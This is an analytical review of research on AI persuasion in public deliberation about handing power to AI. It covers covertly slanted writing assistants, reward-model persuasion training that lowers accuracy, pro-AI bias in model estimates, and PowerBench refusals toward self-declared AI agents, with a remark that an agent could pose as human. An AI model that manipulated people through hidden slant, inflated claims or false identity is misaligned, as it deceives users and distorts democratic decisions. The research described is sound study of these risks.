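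That difference must come from post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. The researchers tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment achieved almost nothing. For the other method, they used 56,283 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far a reply would move the persuadee. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a small version of Llama, an open model that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The largest reported gain from post-training was 51 per cent.

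So a campaign with little money could build a chatbot about as persuasive as a leading commercial model of 2024. But only the developers know what they changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, and greater persuasiveness may have been a side effect of training for something else. An assistant that millions of people consult about a handover could become more persuasive with an ordinary update.

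Of the eight strategies, the instruction to use facts and evidence had the largest effect, at 10.6 points, 27 per cent more than the 8.3 points for the basic instruction. Two techniques with a good reputation among human campaigners did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views at length before offering any argument.

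The researchers also tested tailoring, or fitting an argument to what is known about the person hearing it. Depending on the experiment, the system had the participant's initial rating and written reasons, or those plus details such as age, education, party and trust in AI. No method of using this data added as much as one point.

Claim density connects several of these results. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation under the information instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and differences in claim density accounted for 44 per cent of the explainable variation among all conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an earlier version of the study with champion debaters, reports that claim density also predicted which human persuaders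 did best.

### Why accuracy fell

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated all 466,769 claims for accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of the messages, and their scores agreed well with the model's (a correlation of 0.84). The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 per cent of claims did.

The changes that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. The information instruction lowered the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent for the newer GPT-4o, and for GPT-4.5 from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older version. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points.

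Hackenburg and colleagues then picked the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, training, instructions and use of personal data. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had initially disagreed. Each conversation contained about 22 claims, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

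The evidence suggests, though not strongly, that false claims are a by-product of making many claims rather than something that persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it barely tested the idea. Better evidence is that conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. An organisation that wanted to argue honestly for or against a handover could therefore mislead people just by asking its AI for plenty of evidence.

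### The experiment in which personal data mattered

Tailoring looked much more powerful in an earlier experiment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate propositions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They randomly assigned each person a side to argue and an opponent, which was either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each side had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

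The researchers compared the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after a debate, using debates between two humans without personal data as the baseline. When GPT-4 had personal data, those odds were 81.2 per cent higher (95 per cent confidence interval 26.0 to 160.7), which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 64.4 per cent. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 per cent higher than the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Humans with the data did no better than humans without it, perhaps because they had only minutes to use it.

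The 81 per cent figure overstates the effect of tailoring, because it combines the switch from a human to GPT-4 with the addition of personal data. The effect of the data alone is the gap between the two GPT-4 conditions, 1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.49, or 49 per cent higher odds. That is still a large effect, but it is estimated from 150 debates in each condition. If personal data made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25.

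### Why the two studies disagree about tailoring

Part of the disagreement is probably statistical. The 19-model study was large enough to put the benefit of personal data between 0.2 and 0.6 points. An experiment with 150 debates per condition can detect only large effects, so any effect it finds is likely to be an overestimate.

The length of the messages may explain much of the rest. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. A persuader that can make only one or two arguments benefits from knowing whether the opponent is a retired conservative or a left-wing student. The researchers found no difference in writing style between tailored and untailored debates, and suspect that GPT-4 used the opponent's personal data to decide which issues to raise. A model that can make 25 claims has less need to choose, because it can raise most of the considerations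 that might appeal to someone. It also learns a good deal about the person over seven turns of conversation, so a personal profile adds less.

Newer experiments fit this explanation only loosely. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested donation appeals of at most 280 characters, short enough that any benefit of careful selection should be visible. Participants could donate a 10-cent bonus after reading appeals by GPT-4.5 and by humans. Tailoring by age, gender, politics and religiosity helped in one of the two experiments but not in the other, where appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse.

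In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), tailoring on its own made an AI assistant less persuasive. The 407 participants read about a fictional city planning flood barriers and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended. The assistant then argued against the experts. In some conditions it announced that it would explain things in terms of the person's job or hobbies, and in some it added praise and emojis. The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Either addition alone made it less persuasive, while the two together roughly restored its effect. Announcing the tailoring is clumsy, so the result is weak evidence about subtler methods.

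None of these experiments varied both message length and personal data, which would directly test whether tailoring matters more in short texts. For now, knowing a person's demographic details seems to make a long conversation little more persuasive, and may help a short text more. In a deliberation on succession, tailoring would then be less of a worry in a long conversation with an AI advocate than in a one-paragraph answer from an assistant that remembers its user.

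In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an AI every day for five days. How close they felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they thought it was, depended more on repeated contact than on whether it had any information about them. The experiment did not measure persuasion, but if people come to trust whatever they consult daily, an assistant without any personal data could have an advantage over an unfamiliar human expert.

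### From changing minds to getting people to act

All the results on claim density so far concern opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether the same methods get people to act. In two experiments, AI systems tried to persuade 14,779 UK adults, apart from a control group, to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the welfare of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate page and enter a name and email address. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

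A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. The effects on donations were smaller. People gave 4.9 percentage points more of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition, or about 8p each. In the second experiment, the share who directed a 25p donation to that organisation rose by 6.1 points.

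The second experiment also compared eight strategies, which ranked very differently for getting signatures than for changing opinions. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change what people thought of the petition, but the worst way to get them to sign it (16.2 points). The most effective approach was to let the AI choose how to combine all the strategies (23.7 points). Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act (21.2 points) and leading them step by step from shared values to a pledge (20.6 points) also worked better than facts, as did stirring emotion, warning of future regret and telling people that they were the kind of person who acts on their values.

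The strategies' effects on attitudes were only weakly correlated with their effects on signing (0.18), but eight strategies are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship. How much people felt they had learned is more informative, because it predicted changes in attitude very well (0.85) but not signing (−0.16). The first experiment showed the same pattern.

The most likely explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Someone who already thinks pigs deserve better treatment gains little from more facts about them, but may need prompting to fill in a form. Political scientists call changing people's attitudes persuasion and getting existing supporters to act mobilisation.

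Whether changing minds or mobilising supporters matters more for succession depends on how people decide. In an assembly where every member votes, there is nobody to mobilise, so an AI advocate gains most by changing opponents' minds, and giving them more information helps. In a referendum or a petition campaign, it could also gain by getting existing supporters to act. Mobilisation is harder to reconcile with fair deliberation, because some of the techniques give people no new reason to think the cause is right. The AI in these experiments was also told not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. By the definition used here, getting someone to make a pledge by appealing to their wish to seem consistent comes close to manipulation, even if everything the AI says is true.

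### Persuasion where there are few facts to cite

AI's advantage might shrink on a question like handover, where there are few established facts to cite. Much depends on value judgments, such as whether people should govern themselves even if AI would govern better.

The best evidence that it would shrink comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then had GPT-4 argue against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 0-to-100 scale, but by only 3.8 points when the researchers barred the AI from using evidence. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, or presenting the conversation as a debate, made no detectable difference.

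But the restriction ruled out counterarguments and reasoning as well as evidence, so the AI fell back on analogies, stories and appeals to sympathy for the people affected. A debate about values would still allow an advocate to point out inconsistencies, draw distinctions and follow a principle to its consequences.

Costello and colleagues also cast some doubt on the idea that an AI persuades more by saying more. When they told the AI to be brief, it wrote half as many words and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2, yet belief fell by 13.8 points, at least as much as before. They suggest that persuasion may depend on the right evidence, aimed at the person's own reasons. That would be a kind of tailoring, though to what someone has just said rather than to their age or party.

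However, the result is compatible with the findings on champion debaters. The AI's gain there works out to about 2.6 points for each doubling of the number of claims. At that rate, the cut from 26.2 claims to 17.7 should have reduced persuasion by about 1.5 points, but this experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points.

The flood-barrier experiment suggests that AI can influence people without presenting facts. Yazan and colleagues gave both the experts and the assistant opinions rather than factual claims, and in every condition most of the people who had approved the budget changed their minds after talking to the assistant. Everyone talked to it, so there was no comparison group, and some people might have changed their answer anyway when asked a second time. The city was also fictional, so nobody was attached to its budget, whereas many people have strong feelings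 about human control of the future.

An advocate can also use facts to argue about values. A case for handing control to AI might cite deaths in wars that human leaders started, the error rates of doctors and judges, and AI's record in medicine. Even if accurate, these facts wouldn't settle whether people ought to remain in charge, but a listener might still find 30 of them convincing.

### Experiments on moral questions

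Several experiments in 2026 tested whether AI can change people's moral views. The most informative is *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from duties, such as never intentionally harming an innocent person, and the other was utilitarian, judging actions by their effect on overall well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots and then judged each dilemma themselves.

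The dilemmas made it possible to measure the two kinds of moral thinking separately. In half of them, a harmful act would bring a greater good, so duty says no and utilitarianism says yes. In the other half, the benefit is too small, so both say no. The method assumes that a person follows consequences with probability U and otherwise follows duty with probability D:

share of harmful acts rejected when the benefit is small = U + (1 − U) × D

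share of harmful acts rejected when the benefit is large = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U. Someone who rejects 90 per cent of the acts with small benefits and 60 per cent of the acts with large benefits has U = 0.3 and D = 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86.

Each chatbot moved people towards its own principle. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in duty-based thinking and by 0.98 in utilitarian thinking. Two weeks later, when people judged the dilemmas again without help, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. These were the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered particular answers rather than adopted a principle.

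A second experiment, with 274 Americans, gives some evidence of a broader change. After discussing the dilemmas, people rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had never mentioned, including compulsory organ donation and limits on gun ownership. The duty-based chatbot strengthened duty-based thinking, which was associated with less willingness to vote for all 11 policies. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. Lyu and colleagues think that people who focus on duty feel more responsible for harm caused by a change they vote for than for harm caused by leaving things alone. The estimates are of an indirect effect through people's moral leanings, so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the groups' votes would be.

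Two other experiments point the same way but are less reliable. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view if the rating was low and a more lenient one if it was high. On a nine-point scale, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and both changes were still there two weeks later. People found this chatbot no more convincing than one that avoided moral argument, which suggests that they hadn't noticed its influence. However, the chatbot was pushing ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The researchers report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation.

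*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) used the trolley problem, in which a person can save several lives by causing one death. After reading an AI's counterarguments, 32 per cent of participants reversed their judgment about diverting the trolley with a switch, and 37 per cent reversed their judgment about pushing someone off a footbridge.

None of these experiments on moral questions included human persuaders, so they can't show whether AI keeps its lead over people there. A philosophy teacher with the same 20 dilemmas might do just as well. Even if AI's lead is smaller on moral questions, it may keep some of it, because it can produce moral considerations as quickly as statistics. Nobody knows whether 20 moral considerations persuade people as well as 20 facts do, because the studies of claim density counted only checkable claims.

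The experiments on moral dilemmas are most relevant to AI's role as an adviser. People may well discuss hard moral cases with an assistant long before anyone asks them to vote on a handover. If the assistant always reasons from the same principle, it could change how they vote without mentioning AI succession.

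## AI as drafter: the Habermas Machine and slanted writing assistants

In any deliberation, someone has to summarise what people said, list the options and write the text they vote on, and each of these jobs gives the writer some influence over the outcome without open argument. AI systems can do all of them in seconds. The best-known attempt at this is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to find common ground among people who disagree. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 people in the UK.

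### From private opinions to a group statement

Participants worked in groups of about five and discussed three questions in an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements, and they never spoke to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
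3. A smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election. It repeats the process to get several winners.
4. Participants rank the winning statements, and each of them privately criticises the one that comes top.
5. The system writes revised statements that take the criticisms into account. Participants rank these as well, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

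The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs and keeps near-copies from splitting the vote. If five of the 16 drafts are almost identical, another draft can't win just because supporters are divided among those five.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the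 minority's view. The experiments ran in 2023 on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that is long out of date, and the researchers expected a larger model with the same special training to do better.

### Minority views and agreement

To find out whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues used software that converts text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then calculated the mixture of majority and minority opinions that would produce each statement's position on the line. The minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and its weight in the first statement was also 0.29. In the revised statement, its weight rose to 0.36.

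Suppose the majority's opinions average 80 on a line from 0 to 100 and the minority's average 20. The first statement would be at 0.71 × 80 + 0.29 × 20 = 62.6, and the revision at 0.64 × 80 + 0.36 × 20 = 58.4, so the criticisms would move the text about four points towards the minority. Participants chose the revision over the original about two times in three, and a further experiment confirmed that they liked revisions less when the system had ignored their criticisms.

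The participants, however, tended to move toward the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the divided rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. A minority opposed to a handover might therefore see its objections in the final text and still lose members.

Groups also ended up less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one person doing so in every fifth group. In one sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

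It isn't clear how much of this was due to the AI. Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, but they didn't discuss them, so they are a poor stand-in for people in an ordinary debate. Views converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that a good compromise text has this effect whoever writes it.

The largest shifts came in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, which would be enough to reverse a vote. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no reliable link between how far the machine's statements leaned to one side and how much groups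 shifted. But every group in the assembly used the machine, and none heard expert witnesses, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would have shifted as much with a human drafter.

### Later systems and objections

Two years later, members of the same team acknowledged in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) that the original system prevented exact duplicates among the candidate statements but did nothing else to ensure variety. One model chooses all the candidates, even if the simulated election among them is fair. Tessler and colleagues add that the system may misread people who write in non-standard English, that participants could misstate their opinions to pull the result their way, and that nobody yet knows whether people would take part in good faith with real political stakes.

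The paper also proposes a method for much larger groups. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. People could inspect the text at every level, which is easier than checking one summary of a thousand opinions. The paper says the method still needs testing, but reports early success for a similar tool that drafts notes for X's crowd-sourced fact-checking.

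The Habermas Machine saves the mediator's time, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses this by giving them AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. If people used such representatives to debate a handover to AI, they would already be delegating part of that debate to AI.

Critics have focused on the machine's goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas treated some consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, never as the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's goal, training data and method of counting all build in a view of what deliberation is for. The *Computation and Deliberation* blog post in Communications of the ACM argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in a deliberation, which a system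 that keeps participants apart can hardly do.

The objection to consensus matters a great deal for succession, because a system that maximises endorsement can gain by leaving out whatever divides the group. Suppose three members of a group want AI to have lasting control and two want it to have none. All five might endorse "AI should play a larger part in public decisions, with strong safeguards", which doesn't mention whether people could ever take control back. In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, that maximising endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements. They suggest that AI critics could help people check such texts, or that the work could be split into parts small enough for people to check, as with the virtual tables. Neither would necessarily restore the missing point about control. A statement that records disagreement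 could, and they list that separately as one form common ground can take: "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y".

Ordinary AI summaries may treat minorities worse than the Habermas Machine does. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI is changing life, and asked the writers whether they thought their view was a minority one. Every model they tested represented the minority opinions less well than the rest. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that summaries can depend on the order in which a model receives the contributions. These results are consistent with the minority weight of 0.36, because the Habermas Machine had special training, a voting stage and only five opinions to combine. An assembly secretary who pastes a thousand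 comments into a chatbot has none of these advantages.

One alternative to a single text is a set of statements. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, point to a method that mathematically guarantees that the set represents the range of opinion in the group. The cases for and against a handover could then appear side by side.

### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

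The Habermas Machine's designers wanted it to be impartial. Other researchers have built assistants that deliberately favour one side, to see how they affect the people who write with them. In the first large experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). A third of them wrote alone. The others used an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused for about a second and a half. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue in favour of social media with one group and against it with the other.

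People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. When surveyed afterwards about their own views, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The critical assistant moved people by a similar amount towards the view that social media is bad.

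Few of them noticed. Only 10 per cent of people who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced. Among those who disagreed, 30 per cent did, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only about a fifth thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, including several of the 2023 team, followed in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In one, people wrote about standardised testing in schools with an assistant that favoured it. On a five-point scale, their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's than those of people who wrote alone. That would be about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100,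 close to AI's 12.9 in the UK policy conversations. The match may be a coincidence, since the subjects and the people were different, but the study does show that an assistant that only finishes sentences can have an effect of the same order as one that argues.

The 2023 experiment didn't record people's opinions beforehand, but Williams-Ceci's other experiment recorded them several weeks before the writing task, on the death penalty, voting rights for convicted felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who used the slanted assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's opinions didn't change. Most people again thought the assistant was balanced, and telling them about its bias didn't reduce the shift. The researchers measured attitudes only in the short term, so the effect may fade, as the effects of AI conversations do.

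Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, called this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Under the definition used here, it is manipulation if the assistant presents itself as neutral while following hidden instructions to take a side. Writers can inspect and reject every suggestion they see, but they can't see the opposing suggestions that a balanced assistant would have made.

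All these assistants were strongly slanted. In the 2023 experiment, 86 per cent of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. A commercial assistant with a mild lean on questions about AI would presumably shift people's views less in one sitting, but many users would write with it every day.

### Convenience, first drafts and the choice of considerations

Convenience may explain part of the assistant's influence, but it can't explain all of it. People in paid studies want to finish, and pressing a key is easier than composing a sentence. In the 2023 data, the assistant shifted the opinions expressed in the posts by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1 among people who wrote for less than 160 seconds, and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But the slower writers had plenty of time to write five sentences of their own, and participants wrote 63 per cent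 of their sentences without accepting any suggestions. In the standardised testing experiment, about 30 per cent of those with the assistant accepted no suggested words, and even they moved towards the view its suggestions supported.

Another possibility is that people anchor on a first draft and change only what is clearly wrong. The best evidence on drafts comes from Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults wrote a paragraph on each of three political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version, based on the person's rating of the proposition, their notes or their full paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed it only 23 per cent of the time, mostly in minor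 ways, and preferred it to their own paragraph 63 per cent of the time.

Nobody had told these models to take a side, but their drafts still changed the opinions expressed. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when AI had helped. Most writers said they would not want AI to make their politics look more extreme. Saving effort can't explain why writers preferred the AI's paragraph, because they had already written their own. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better. That could be anchoring, or they may have valued clear prose enough to overlook a small change in meaning.

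If members of an assembly let an assistant write the opinions they submit, an AI mediator will be looking for common ground among positions that seem firmer and more extreme than the members' own. The positions will also resemble one another more, and a hesitant majority could look decided, because AI changed the weakest writing most. It made people who had sounded unsure seem 18 points more confident, and those who had sounded confident less than 3 points more so.

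An assistant also influences people through which considerations it suggests. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people right after they had written with a slanted assistant, replaying each person's session on screen. Writers said they had asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion instead of what they thought. If it seemed true, they kept it, then added their own examples and wording until it felt like theirs. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one critical suggestion after another because "they weren't wrong". Although each point was reasonable, the participant ended up with a different essay from the one they had planned.

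Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, sorting the content into 20 topics such as addiction, loneliness and global connection. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about four times as high. In the parts they wrote themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. These figures may exaggerate the assistant's influence, because it continued the writer's own text and often suggested topics the writer was already heading towards. The comparison between the groups is more reliable, because people were assigned an assistant at random. The group with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and the other group wrote more about staying in touch.

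The choice of considerations doesn't fully explain the change in people's views. In Williams-Ceci's first experiment, another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and this had a weaker effect than receiving them as suggestions while writing. The difference may arise because people adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find the assistant's points easier to remember. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

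In the Habermas Machine, anchoring and the choice of considerations could have a combined effect. Participants write their opinions before they see any AI text, which protects them from the problem that Bhat's interviewees described. They then rank and criticise what the machine has written. Their criticisms can move the statement towards one side or the other, and the measure of minority weight detects this. It would not detect that a consideration was missing if none of the drafts contained it and nobody thought to ask for it.

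### Two ballot questions on a handover

A ballot question is the shortest text in a deliberation and the one that most people read. Suppose an assembly has agreed to put a proposal to a referendum. AI systems that pass independent safety tests would take over long-term policy on climate, disease and defence, and people would have no means of taking these powers back. The organisers ask an assistant for a short, neutral question, and it could reasonably offer either of these:

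- **Question A:** Should AI systems that pass independent safety tests take responsibility for long-term policy on climate, disease and defence?
- **Question B:** Should people permanently give up the power to overrule AI systems on long-term policy on climate, disease and defence?

Both describe the proposal accurately, neither uses loaded language, and "yes" means the same thing in each. They differ in what they leave out.

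| Consideration | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI systems must pass independent tests | Included | Left out |
| People can't take the powers back | Left out | Included |
| Who sets the tests, and what counts as a pass | Left out | Left out |
| People could delegate for ten years instead, or wait | Left out | Left out |

Among 100 hypothetical voters, 30 support the proposal and 45 oppose it, however it is described. The other 25 like the idea of tested AI but dislike the idea of permanently losing control, and they vote according to whichever one the question mentions. Question A passes 55 to 45 and Question B fails 30 to 70, even though no voter has heard a false statement or any argument.

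These numbers are invented. Tessler and colleagues note that polls can be sensitive to the wording of a question, but the size of the effect for a handover is unknown. It would probably be small among members of the assembly, who would have discussed permanence for days, and larger among the public, many of whom would first read the details on the ballot paper.

A longer question could mention both the tests and the permanence. It would still allow only a yes or a no, so people who want a ten-year trial would have to choose between two things they don't want. If the trial were added as a third option, it might well win as the compromise. The drafter therefore has some power over the result even when every sentence is accurate and complete, because the drafter decides how many options there are.

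The organisers could edit whatever the assistant gave them. But if they behaved like the writers in the experiments, they would confirm that Question A was true and perhaps change a word. An omission is harder to spot than an error, because there is nothing on the page to disagree with. Bhat and colleagues recommend that assistants offer several alternatives instead of one polished text, and that suggestions that could change a writer's direction appear outside the line being typed. For a ballot, organisers could similarly have supporters and opponents of the handover each write a question before either side sees a draft, since the opponents would probably mention that the handover was permanent.

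## Which way models lean when the subject is AI

A persuasive AI biases a deliberation only if its skill helps one side more than the other. In a debate about AI succession, that could happen because one side uses AI more, or because the models bring up one side's case more often or argue it better. The evidence on the models' own lean is mostly indirect, and comes from studies of salaries, office rivalries and feminism.

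### Overrating AI as a field

Models tend to overrate AI in everyday advice. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports three experiments on the same 11 models. In the first, the researchers asked 100 times for a ranked list of five recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose or what kind of company to start. None of the questions mentioned AI, yet it appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about studies and start-ups, but in only 41 per cent of those about investments. Nobody can say what the right share would be, and every question asked for the best or most promising current options, which favours a fashionable field. The researchers therefore don't count this result as bias.

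The other two experiments compared the models' estimates with official figures. For salaries, the researchers took 2,004 jobs from US Department of Labor records, half of them with AI-related titles, and matched the two halves by year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated salaries by an average of 11.0 per cent for the AI jobs and 3.5 per cent for the others.

To test whether the title alone was responsible, the researchers then swapped titles within 495 matched pairs of jobs and kept every other detail the same. The AI title raised the models' salary predictions by 10.2 per cent. Some increase is reasonable, since the AI jobs in these pairs did pay 2.7 per cent more, but the predictions were still about 7 per cent higher than that difference justifies (1.102 ÷ 1.027 = 1.073).

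The third experiment asked for the number of degrees and other qualifications that a university programme had awarded in a given year. It compared AI programmes only with similar ones in computing, so a general enthusiasm for technology could not explain the result. The researchers measured overestimation as

(1 + predicted number) ÷ (1 + actual number)

and found that this ratio was 28 per cent higher for AI programmes. If a model correctly predicted 19 degrees for a programme in networking, a gap of that size would have it predict about 25 for a matching AI programme that had also awarded 19. The formula adds one to each number because about a third of the programmes had awarded nothing that year. It also makes small mistakes look large, since predicting one degree where there were none doubles the ratio. When the researchers looked only at programmes with a figure for the previous year,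 the gap fell to 15 per cent.

All 11 models leaned the same way on salaries and on degrees. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several causes, including training texts that link AI with growth and promise, instructions that identify the model as an AI assistant, and training that rewards ambitious-sounding answers. The training texts alone could produce this lean, even if the model had no stake in AI's success.

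Although none of this evidence concerns AI's fitness to govern, a deliberation on a handover would depend heavily on estimates of how well AI systems perform, and assistants would probably supply many of them. If they inflated AI's record in medicine or administration by as much as they inflate salaries in AI, the case for a handover would look better than it is. Trabelsi and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models express more positive attitudes than people do towards artificial general intelligence, and that they tend to prefer AI-written text when they compare texts. The second preference would matter if an assembly used a model to sort or summarise written submissions, although it would help whichever side had used AI to write its submissions.

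### Refusing AI agents that ask for power

Models look much less favourable to AI when an AI system asks for help. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 24 models refuse requests that would shift power from one party to another. Each request described a situation and asked for help without naming any illegal or harmful method. When the user was human, the models refused 3 per cent of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 15 per cent of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 24 per cent of requests to take someone else's power for oneself.

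The researchers then rewrote the requests so that the user said it was an AI agent. They left out requests about health, since an agent has no health to improve. The odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of request (odds ratios of 2.0 to 2.2). Doubling the odds would raise a 20 per cent chance of refusal to 33 per cent. The models were also warier of AI agents in general, but this effect was smaller. For requests that shift no power but that a cautious assistant might decline, such as dark fiction or a one-sided argument on a divisive issue, the odds of refusal were 1.4 times as high.

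The models treated AI agents and humans most differently when the request was to take power from an individual. When the request was to take power from a whole society, they often refused humans too, so there was less room for a difference. More capable models were more biased against AI agents on the requests about power, though the evidence that this pattern is specific to power is weak.

These figures have limits. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and recorded only the first reply, so a persistent agent might have had more success. Rewriting a request for an AI agent also changed some details of the situation. An agent that learned of the bias could also claim to be human.

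### Why the two results are compatible

The studies measure different things. Trabelsi and colleagues asked what AI is worth to people as a career, a subject or an investment, while Martorell and colleagues asked whether a model would help an AI system gain power. A model can overestimate the salary of a machine learning engineer and still refuse to help an AI agent push out its supervisor.

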